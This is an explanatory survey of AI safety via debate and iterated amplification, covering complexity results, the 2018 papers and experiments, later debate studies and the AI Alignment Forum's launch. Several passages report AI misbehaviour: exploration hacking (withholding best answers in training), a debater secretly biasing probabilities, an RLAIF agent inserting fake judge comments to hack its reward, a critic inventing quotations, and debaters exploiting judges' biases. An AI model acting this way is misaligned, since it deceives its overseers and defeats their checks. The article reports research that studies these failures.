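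The results also hold when Alice proposes the solution herself, as long as people could in principle have checked her entire argument step by step. This condition rules out obfuscated arguments, because an honest Bob can examine every step and find the mistake. It also excludes some of the most important cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a very powerful AI may be able to solve a problem for which there is no argument of manageable length that humans could check. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving compare their aim to that of cryptography, where researchers prove guarantees from explicit assumptions that are meant to match how systems behave in practice.

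The 2023 paper treats human judgement as a black box that anyone can question but nobody can look inside, which rules out some famous results. In ordinary complexity theory, a single untrusted AI could convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE question. The proof turns the question into algebra and tests the result at random numerical points, which can't be done with human judgement, such as a person's opinion of a contract. The theorem is false when the problem includes a black box. Debate between two opponents does not need the algebra, so Theorem 1 remains true.

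A result "relativises" if it still holds when everyone has access to the same black box. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) cites Irving and Simon Marshall's 2025 argument that results about AI oversight must relativise. This seems a sensible test as long as people are the judges, though passing it does not make a protocol practical.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and co-authors returned to obfuscated arguments in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. Alice divides her claim into subclaims as before, but Bob now estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then say where his estimate is wrong. If she doesn't know where her argument fails, she has no advantage over him. As Holland and colleagues summarise the result, an honest debater can win with computing power comparable to a dishonest opponent's if certain stability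 assumptions hold. Roughly, the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the subclaims.

That is progress against dishonest arguments, but it makes honest ones harder to construct. Many correct arguments have dozens of steps that all have to hold, so small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An honest debater has to find an argument whose conclusion remains convincing despite small doubts about its steps. This helps explain why Irving still said in 2026 that obfuscated arguments had no good solution.

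The 2023 theorem also only partly removes the assumption of an error-free judge. It allows for random disagreement among people, but not for mistakes they all tend to make. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists such systematic errors among the open problems in the theory of debate, along with exploration hacking. In exploration hacking, a debater withholds its best answers during training so that training never reinforces them, which would undermine the assumption of optimal play.

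### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. They returned to debaters with unlimited computing power and proved that reading on the order of log n bits is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the length of the question.

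The method is cross-examination again. The judge's whole calculation can be represented as a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that she got wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, that gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with m gates, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

They also proved that the judge cannot manage with many fewer bits. If the answer can depend on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing at random what to read saves at most about three. For a question of a million bits, the minimum is about 20. The paper's conclusion says 20 bits are enough however complex the problem is, but this leaves out a factor that depends on the problem. If the judge's circuit has n³ gates, the formula gives about 63. That is still very few, but a bit in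 this theory is the output of a logic gate. A person would need to read much more to judge one step of an argument about medicine or law.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even if the judge always reaches the right verdict, Alice may have several honest ways to win. Holland and colleagues describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is, but choose evidence that also suggests someone neglected its maintenance, which the judge didn't ask about.

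They studied this in the 2023 protocol with random judgements. Alice knows a hidden fact with two possible values, and she raises or lowers every probability she reports by a small amount, Δ, depending on which value is true. Their theorems assume that both debaters take enough samples to estimate the probabilities well:

- If Δ is less than 1/(16d), where d is 150K rounded up, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of what an unbiased computation would give.
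- The information that the debate reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until most of the hidden fact is out. This assumes that the fact was uncertain to begin with and that every step has a probability between 1 and 99 per cent.

For K = 1, the first condition allows a bias of just under 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that level, Δ²T reaches one after nearly six million steps, so the leak matters only in very long debates. A larger bias would reveal the fact sooner but would also make an honest Bob more likely to catch Alice.

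A partial remedy is to let Bob also challenge Alice's average bias over the last W rounds. Holland and colleagues prove that this reduces her chance of winning to at most 1 in 150 if Δ is at least 1/(d√W), and that an unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins at least three times in five. With K = 1, a window of 256 rounds can catch a bias of 1/2,400. However, the judge must do more work, and Alice can still use a smaller bias in a longer debate.

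## The October 2018 amplification paper and its training procedure

The complexity results describe what perfectly trained AI systems could do under a weak judge, but not how to train them. In October 2018, Christiano and colleagues proposed a training procedure for amplification that was detailed enough to implement as a program.

### A signal for tasks beyond human scale

The paper introduces amplification to machine learning researchers as a way to get a training signal for tasks it classifies as "beyond human scale". One person can neither perform such a task nor understand it well enough to judge an AI system's performance.

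Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for wanting such a signal. AI systems could learn tasks that nobody can currently train them to do, and designers could stop relying on proxies such as satisfaction ratings. Only the second reason concerns safety, so the first could interest researchers who had never read the blog posts.

In its announcement of 22 October, OpenAI said the method requires people to be able to split a piece of the task into clearly smaller pieces, and to do the very smallest pieces themselves. For example, nobody can manage every detail of a large network's security, but a person can divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. A person can also judge whether one line of a log file is suspicious. Training can then start with tasks as small as checking a log line and progress to larger ones.

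### The agent, the expert and the predictor

The procedure trains an agent, X, a neural network that answers questions, with the help of an expert, H, who knows how to split questions up. The amplified system, Amplifyᴴ(X), is H working with several copies of X. To answer a question Q, H asks X a fixed number of useful subquestions, one at a time, and then uses the replies to answer Q. X then learns from Amplifyᴴ(X) as an ordinary machine learning system would learn from H alone.

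This version uses supervised learning to train X to predict the amplified system's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use reinforcement learning instead, with a reward function learned from the amplified system.

X needs far more examples than a person could provide, so the procedure trains another network, H′, to predict which subquestions H would ask and what H would conclude from the replies. H′ combines the jobs of the questioner and the checker, which Irving and colleagues treat as separate modules. H′ should need much less data than X because it only learns how to divide questions and combine answers.

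Four processes run in parallel:

1. **Record the expert.** H answers a sample of questions with X's help. The program saves the full transcript of each, including every subquestion, every reply and the final answer.
2. **Train the predictor.** H′ learns to predict H's decisions in those transcripts.
3. **Generate answers.** H′ and X together answer many more questions. The program saves each question with its final answer.
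4. **Train the agent.** X learns to give those final answers directly.

The expert takes part only in the recording. In the 2018 experiments, H was a short program and not a person.

### The fifth power of a permutation

One of the paper's five test tasks shows what each part does. A permutation σ sends every element of a set to an element of the same set, and no two elements go to the same place. The notation σ⁵(x) means applying σ five times, starting from x. The experiments went up to 64 elements and powers up to 63, but eight elements are enough for an example:

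| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 |

H computes an even power by applying half the power twice, and adds one more step for an odd power. The fifth power is therefore σ⁵(x) = σ(σ²(σ²(x))). To find σ⁵(1), H asks three things:

| Subquestion | Where the reply comes from | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| What is σ²(1)? | X | 6 |
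| What is σ²(6)? | X | 3 |
| What is σ(3)? | Looked up in the list | 7 |

H then answers 7. The paper calls the lookup a primitive question, meaning one that always gets the correct answer immediately without going to X.

If H handled the question, the whole exchange becomes training data for H′, which learns to break σ⁵(1) into σ²(1), σ² of the result, and one final lookup. If H′ handled it, only the question σ⁵(1) and its answer, 7, are added to X's training data, without the two intermediate squares. X learns squares when they are sampled as questions themselves, and H′ can answer those with two lookups and no help from X.

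Squares therefore have to come up often. Christiano and colleagues first picked one of the ranges 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63 at random, and then a power within it, so about a fifth of the questions were squares or cubes. If they had chosen powers evenly from 2 to 63, only about 3 per cent would have been. In a realistic task such as transit planning, the designer would have to find a set of questions that covers every subquestion people might ask, which is much harder than it is for permutations.

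X receives the full list of where the elements go, while H and H′ see only the questions and replies. This arrangement is meant for material too long for a person to read. If asked about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, H could divide the question without reading the document and look at small parts as needed. In the blog posts, Christiano had also limited what each worker sees, but for security. X can also process the list once and then answer many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

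### Why the target keeps moving

X starts by answering at random, so the amplified system can compute only squares and cubes, which H can compute alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X for squares and cubes, which lets the amplified system compute every power up to 7. Once X has learned those, the amplified system can compute powers up to 15, then 31, then 63 as training continues.

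X's training targets therefore change as it learns. Suppose X has not yet mastered squares and answers that σ²(1) is 5. H′ then asks for σ²(5). Even if X correctly answers 5, σ(5) is 2, so X trains on the false answer that σ⁵(1) is 2. The procedure does not detect the mistake. But the program discarded each pair after training on it about ten times, and once X is better at squares, the same question produces the correct answer, 7.

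The task H′ has to learn also changes, because H′ must respond to replies from X, which keeps changing. The recording of H therefore continues throughout training. To make training more stable, Christiano and colleagues generated answers with a running average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one. Early tests suggested that this helped.

Mistakes also build up from level to level. A fifth power needs two correct squares, so if X gets 95 per cent of squares right and its errors are independent, the amplified system will get about 90 per cent of fifth powers right. If X copied every error at every level, 99 per cent accuracy on squares and cubes would fall to about 85 per cent on powers from 32 to 63. A network can average out some random errors, so the real loss may be smaller. Still, X has to be very reliable on easy questions before it can learn hard ones.

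### What X does with the decomposition

Working out σ⁶³ entirely by H's method would take 63 lookups, arranged in a tree five levels deep. Each training example covers only one level, with two questions to X and one lookup. The trained X answers directly, without asking subquestions.

X doesn't have to reach the answer the way H does. In the example above, 1 belongs to a cycle of six elements, so a network could find σ⁵(1) by going back one step from 1 to 7. Christiano and colleagues considered this freedom important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. This freedom only partly resolves Dai's objection about translation, because X may translate whole sentences but still learns from translations by workers who handled fragments.

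In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) pointed out that X can't learn to do everything the amplified system does. The number of subquestions can grow exponentially with the size of a problem, and in general one call to a network can't replace that much work. For example, people can reduce 384 × 19 to single-digit products and multiplications by ten, but a small network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even when trained on correct answers. AlphaZero has the same limitation and still plays extremely well, so a network that only approximates the result of a huge tree can be valuable. Evans and colleagues also suggested keeping the amplified system after training and using it when the fast network is not good enough.

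### Where the goal comes from

The loop closely resembles Expert Iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) tested on the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. In both Expert Iteration and AlphaZero, a fast network learns to imitate the moves that a slow search chooses, and then guides the next search. In one test on Hex, a search guided by a trained network won 97 per cent of its games against the same kind of search without a network. In amplification, H and the copies of X replace the search.

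Yudkowsky had pointed out in March that amplification has no outside objective like the rules of Hex. Christiano and colleagues' contribution was to show that similar training can work without such an objective, when the task is defined only by how the expert splits questions and combines answers.

For permutations, the splitting rule effectively defines the right answer. For a transit system, H also has to make value judgements. "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" expresses the hope that X will learn to make these judgements while it learns to make forecasts. In the usual approach, designers write a reward function and then train a capable agent to maximise it, so any mistake in the reward is already there when the agent becomes capable.

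Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behaviour by finding a reward function that would explain it. When a task is too hard for people, the inference also has to account for their mistakes. For example, a planner who rejects a tram line may dislike trams or may have underestimated demand. Christiano and colleagues argue that the planner's behaviour cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody ever observes people's true preferences. Amplification would give the planner a better forecast and learn from the decision that follows.

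Amplification differs from debate partly because an independent copy of X, rather than a debater with a position to defend, answers the subquestions. It also provides feedback on each step, while debate produces one verdict on a whole exchange.

### The assumption that several copies beat one

Christiano and colleagues say their key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy alone. Otherwise, X would have nothing to learn from the person and copies working together. They use the transit example to argue for this assumption. A single copy would have to make a snap judgement between the two designs, but it should choose better if it first sees other copies' answers about usefulness, cost and risk.

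They compare this to organising a team of people, and give three reasons why it should be easier:

- **The teamwork can be inefficient.** If ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, X can still learn from them.
- **The copies can take turns.** Many tasks are hard to do in parallel, which is an obstacle for human teams, but one copy can wait until another has finished.
- **The copies have no competing interests.** Each trains only to solve the problem it receives, so nobody has to manage incentives or office politics.

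Human organisations often outperform individuals despite all these difficulties, which the authors take as support for the assumption.

The argument about inefficiency is persuasive but incomplete, because a small gain is useful only if X keeps most of it. If amplification adds 10 per cent and X ends up 5 per cent below the amplified system, each round leaves X about 4.5 per cent better. If X ends up 10 per cent below, it finishes slightly worse than it started. The gains also have to continue, and Christiano's 2016 work on obstructions had described how they could stop. The argument about competing interests depends on the assumption that training gives X the aims people intended, which Yudkowsky and Armstrong had questioned. The comparison with organisations is not close either, since their members can study a problem for years, while each copy of X answers one question and stops.

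Evans and colleagues call it a "strong assumption" that people can break every task into slightly easier ones. Later experiments with language models suggest that the benefit of extra copies depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with teams that used the same amount of computing. Teams did up to 80.8 per cent better on financial reasoning and up to 70 per cent worse on planning tasks whose steps had to follow in order. The 2018 assumption is easier to satisfy, because amplification can use extra computing for coordination.

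*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes models that call themselves on parts of a long input. These calls helped when the answer depended on information spread densely through the text, but on one set of questions about computer code, a version without them beat every version that used them.

Christiano and colleagues expected that a sufficiently capable X might eventually choose the subquestions too. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested human raters with a model that divided up the task in this way. Groups of raters were right 64.5 per cent of the time with the model's help, compared with 62.5 per cent unaided. But on questions the model got wrong when working alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent.

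## The toy experiments of 2018 and what they could show

Both of OpenAI's 2018 papers included experiments on small problems whose answers the researchers already knew. An ideal test of debate would use agents that reason better than their judge, but no AI system at the time could argue well in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues therefore gave their agents information that the judge lacked, using greater knowledge as a substitute for better reasoning. Many later experiments made the same substitution, and results have been weaker in those that did not.

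### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The debate experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two agents see a digit that is hidden from the judge. One agent has to tell the truth about which digit it is, and the other has to lie. They take turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, for a total of four pixels in one version of the game and six in another. They can reveal only pixels that contain ink and cannot alter them.

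The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen inked pixels. They froze it before the games began because training it during play would have required the right answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody knows them. The agents did not learn either, but chose their pixels by tree search, trying out 10,000 continuations for each move and using the judge's network to determine how each one would end.

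| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Debate, liar can adapt | Debate, liar commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the second-to-last column, the judge picked from all ten digits, and any wrong choice was a win for the liar. In the last column, the liar had to name one false digit before play and stick to it, and the judge considered only the two claimed digits. To make this as hard as possible for the honest agent, Irving and colleagues played a game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss if any lie succeeded.

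Commitment helps because the honest agent then knows what to disprove. If the digit is a 2 and the liar has committed to 5, the honest agent can show ink at the lower left, where a 5 usually has none. If the liar can wait, the honest agent's three pixels have to help rule out all nine wrong digits at once. Irving and colleagues connect this to their argument that short debates can be enough.

Moving second also helped. In the six-pixel game without commitment, the honest agent won 81.5 per cent of the time when it moved second and 67.4 per cent when it moved first. With commitment, the gap shrank to three percentage points.

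The lies that still worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 could pass for an 8, and a 4 for a 9, because nearly all of their ink falls where the 8 or 9 also has ink. The honest agent could have won by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules allowed only inked pixels. Irving and colleagues thought this pattern was probably an artifact of that rule. More generally, the honest side can win a debate only if the rules let it present the evidence it needs.

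The experiment tested whether honesty has an advantage when both sides play well and neither can fake the evidence, and in this game it did. The design guaranteed good play by giving the search full access to the judge, so the experiment did not test whether agents could learn to play this way. The comparison with random pixels is also weak, since any agent that chooses pixels carefully might beat that baseline. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later follow-up, added the missing comparison with a single agent that argues alone. It also trained judges on the pixels that agents actually choose, whereas the 2018 judge was trained on random pixels, even though a liar picked half of the pixels it saw in the debates.

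### The cat-or-dog game

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game in ordinary language. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them has to lie about which it is. They can draw rectangles that the judge sees on a blank background, and each can reveal one pixel per game.

In the paper's example, the honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar answers that the animal is a dog playing in grass and that the green spot is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that if it were grass, the top or bottom of the rectangle would also be green. Each answer commits the liar to more claims about the picture, until the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel and the honest debater reveals it. One pixel is usually enough, because a debater who doesn't challenge a false claim about a colour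 has in effect accepted it.

The researchers played the game informally and found it "extremely difficult to lie" against someone who knew how to play. They did not report how many games they played, and they left formal tests for later. They also conceded that a reader could accept the result for cats and dogs and still doubt that debate would work for complicated moral questions, which can't be settled by revealing a pixel.

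### Five tasks for amplification

The amplification experiments needed no judge and no opponent. Christiano and colleagues wanted to know whether their training loop would work at all, given that the agent, X, learns from targets that change as it improves and that nobody supplies the correct answers. They chose five tasks from computer science and wrote a short program to play the expert, H:

| Task | Question for X | How the expert splits it | Calls to the expert |
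|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Permutation powers | Where does an element end up after up to 63 steps? | Apply half the steps twice | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that fit a pattern? | Put 0 in the first blank, then 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
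| Union find | What label belongs to the group that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first step, then ask about the rest of the route | 24,000 |

Training began with problems of size 8, such as permutations of eight elements. The size grew towards 64 as X reached 85 per cent accuracy at predicting its targets.

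Christiano and colleagues compared X with a network trained directly on correct answers. X learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown. The ordinary network needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to the expert. This reduced the expert's work but not the overall training, since X still trained on a huge number of questions. Generating the answers for X to learn from took about as much computation as the learning, so the total computation per question roughly doubled.

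The shortest-path task is the most interesting of the five because its splitting rule doesn't contain the answer. To find the first step of a route, the expert asks X for one suggestion, then either asks X for another or picks a neighbouring point at random. If both are valid steps, it asks X for distances and keeps the one that seems closer to the destination. X's early suggestions and distances are poor, and they have to improve together.

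The results support the claims that training can remain stable while the target keeps moving, and that a network can learn to split a problem from far fewer examples than it needs to learn to solve it. Christiano and colleagues expected splitting to take fewer examples in realistic tasks too, since splitting a question with X's help is easier than answering it without X. But they thought realistic tasks would require many more expert calls, because imitating a person might take a high-quality language model.

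They also listed what the experiments had simplified:

- A program split the questions, so the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They also do not show whether a network could learn the messy ways in which people would do it.
- All five tasks have answers that a program can compute. This made progress easy to measure, but the method is meant for tasks where neither a program nor a person can supply the answer.
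- X learned by imitating the amplified system's answers instead of by reinforcement learning.
- The training questions already covered every subquestion the expert would ask.

Because of the first simplification, the experiments did not test the assumption that critics of amplification had disputed most. Dai had asked whether people who see only fragments can do useful work, and a program that halves an exponent provides no evidence about that. The experiments also did not address Yudkowsky's doubts about alignment, because X could be wrong about a permutation but could not deceive anyone about it, and the expert never had to make a value judgement.

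### Debates about stories the judge has not read

Once researchers could test debate in ordinary language, they began by giving debaters the same kind of advantage as in the MNIST game. The debaters read a story, and the judge, who hasn't read it, has to answer a difficult comprehension question about it from the QuALITY dataset. The first attempts, in 2022, used debates of only one or two turns and did not make judges more accurate, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

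In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with longer debates between skilled people. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Each debater had to defend one of two answers and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert, a "consultant", who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

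Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The scoring rule gives another way to compare them. A judge who gave the right answer a probability p and continued for t extra rounds scored

log₂ p − 0.05t.

A judge who gives up at the start and answers 50 per cent scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so on average they would have done better to answer 50 per cent immediately than to question the consultant.

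Michael and colleagues also examined the judges' mistakes. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 33 per cent the judge had stopped too soon. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The researchers concluded that more skilled experts would make debate work better and consultancy worse, though they recognised that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too.

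Debate showed no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges scored 78 per cent with debates and 80 per cent with consultancies, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving them. They did better when the model defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one.

A few months later, stronger results came from debates between language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question and tested both people and language models as judges:

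| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This result is the most direct early support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since nobody told the system which arguments were true.

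The consultancy result may be flawed. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, pointed out in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge was far too easy to exploit and believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), he and his colleagues used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters by self-play instead of only selecting their best arguments. Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 per cent. Debate was the only method they tested in which stronger AI experts significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

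The genuine quotations in these experiments play the same role as the pixels in 2018. A debater can choose a misleading passage but cannot invent one, and the judge initially knows nothing about the story. Debate may therefore have helped mainly by giving the judge evidence, rather than by helping the judge reason about it.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, separated these two kinds of help by also using tasks where the judge sees everything the debaters see. All participants were language models, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant an answer at random. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could not see the text, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

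Consultancy is also an easy baseline for debate to beat when the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Irving and colleagues had wanted agents to choose their own answers, and Kenton and colleagues tested this as well. In that setup, wrong answers convinced the judges less often in debate than in consultancy.

The mixed results may depend on the critic and the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming problem or a visual puzzle, while a critic argued that the solution was right or wrong. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was right. The researchers scored the judge on how well it identified both right and wrong solutions. Hearing the debate rather than only the solver's defence raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of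 five pairings of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings and the successful ones also used the most capable models.

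They also found that leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The complexity results depend on a long exchange that narrows a dispute step by step, so an experiment in which one criticism produces the whole effect offers them little support. A commenter on the forum version, *When does debate help a weak judge*, objected that the format was closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree. The researchers accepted that it was not adversarial and said they wanted to test opposed incentives next.

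### Training against a weaker judge

None of this shows what agents learn when they train against a judge for a long time, which the MNIST search also left untested. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model judges instead of a person. Their agent was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was a smaller model, Flash Lite, that stayed fixed throughout training.

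The agent played both Alice, who solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share r of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90 per cent of her solutions before training was a third complete. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as they had been at the start. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without Bob, and did not collapse afterwards. An agent trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The researchers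 saw no clear sign of the cycling that the 2018 paper had raised as a concern.

The training worked only with a limit on the length of Bob's criticism. In early runs without one, Bob learned that the judge favoured long critiques and soon won almost every game. The researchers now think that debate training will probably lead to exploitation of the judge unless the rules prevent it. They contrast their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections.

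The debaters' behaviour is harder to reconcile with the 2018 hope that both agents would learn to be honest. One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on Alice losing, and he learned to attack her anyway. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. However, the arguments did not become honest, and Alice's replies relied on capital letters and accusations.

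Training the critic more may not help much either. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training by letting each side pick its best argument from several attempts. According to the DeepMind researchers' summary, adding a critic made the solver more accurate, but optimising the critic added little.

### People as judges

Debate was originally meant for human judges, and the first concern about them in the 2018 paper was belief bias. Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 people, who answered questions about ten scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending the true statement and the other a false one.

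The debates raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while accuracy after consultancies fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but random guessing would score 50 per cent, so a debate that only confused people would have produced about half the improvement. When the researchers pooled several people's verdicts, much as Irving and colleagues had suggested, and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose further, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

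Language models did not benefit in the same way. When the researchers gave them no false beliefs to start with, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues think the models probably had most of the facts already, so debate could add little. Experiments with AI judges may therefore be a poor guide to how human judges would do.

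The other danger is a debater who deliberately exploits the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used language models to help write 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accuses the real culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. In 64 of them, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, using extra length, technical jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing that the reader might hold on to. Each of 369 people then judged one debate.

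The manipulations moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques were all in this direction, ranging from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Only 30 per cent of the participants who saw a manipulated debate correctly identified which side it favoured.

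Two features of the study's design limit what it shows about debate. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way, so the estimate applies to tricks that had already worked on a model. They also rewrote one side's speeches without changing the opponent's, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the trick. The study shows that people are vulnerable to these techniques, but it does not test whether a trained debater, who would have a reason to expose them, could counter them.

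Judges were also right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second, whereas in the MNIST game the second player had the advantage. But there were only four detective stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so some of the gap between 63 and 41 per cent may come from the stories themselves.

### Splitting tasks among people

The corresponding test for amplification is to have people split the problems. Ought, the nonprofit that studied factored cognition, built a web app called Mosaic in which people answer a question by passing subquestions to others. In its *Progress update* of July 2018, Ought reported that it had run only informal tests in which a single person did every part of the work. It planned sessions with about five people to find out how much harder the work becomes when participants are isolated from one another.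 Someone who splits a problem alone remembers the whole problem at every step, so the informal tests could not address Dai's objection.

By December 2018, Ought had also begun a project called Relay, with its own app, to see how people divide work when the software does not force them into a tree of questions. LessWrong's page on *Ought* lists a July 2020 post by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans on solving mathematics problems by relay. Ought tended to choose ambitious targets, such as having people who had never read a textbook solve its hardest exercises in short shifts. Success would have been strong evidence for amplification, but failure would have been hard to interpret, because no experiment with volunteers can come close to the size of the trees Christiano had in mind.

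## The launch of the AI Alignment Forum and the amplification sequence

Ten days after Christiano and colleagues posted the amplification paper, the team that ran LessWrong opened the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on alignment. Over the next three months Christiano published a series of 23 posts about amplification there. Unlike the paper, which was for machine learning researchers, the series was for people who already followed discussions of alignment and wanted to know how the ideas related to each other.

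### A forum for more than one school

Raymond Arnold, who developed the AI Alignment Forum with Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace and Jim Babcock, explained why a new site was needed in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta* (Arnold, 2018). MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum had become difficult to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. It also served only one approach to alignment, and its moderators had treated most machine learning as off-topic. Arnold wanted people with different approaches to talk to each other. The developers asked people invited to the beta how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. The 34 who replied gave MIRI-style theory 4.4 out of 5 and machine learning research like that of OpenAI or DeepMind 4.2.

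The invitation-only beta began on 10 July 2018. When the site launched on 29 October, Habryka wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that it had been in open beta for two months, so the closed beta probably lasted until about the end of August. The new forum replaced MIRI's old one, and the developers worked with MIRI to import the old posts and redirect their addresses.

Arnold had called the forum "semi-private", which was true of writing but not of reading. It had between 50 and 100 members at the launch, mostly researchers at places such as MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and the developers intended to add others slowly. Everyone else took part through LessWrong:

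- Every post and comment on the forum also appeared on LessWrong, where any user could reply.
- A reply from a non-member stayed on LessWrong unless a forum member promoted it.
- Each site kept its own karma, the score that readers' votes give to posts and users. On LessWrong, users could see both scores.
- If members often promoted a user's contributions and voted for them, the site recommended that user to the moderators as a possible member.

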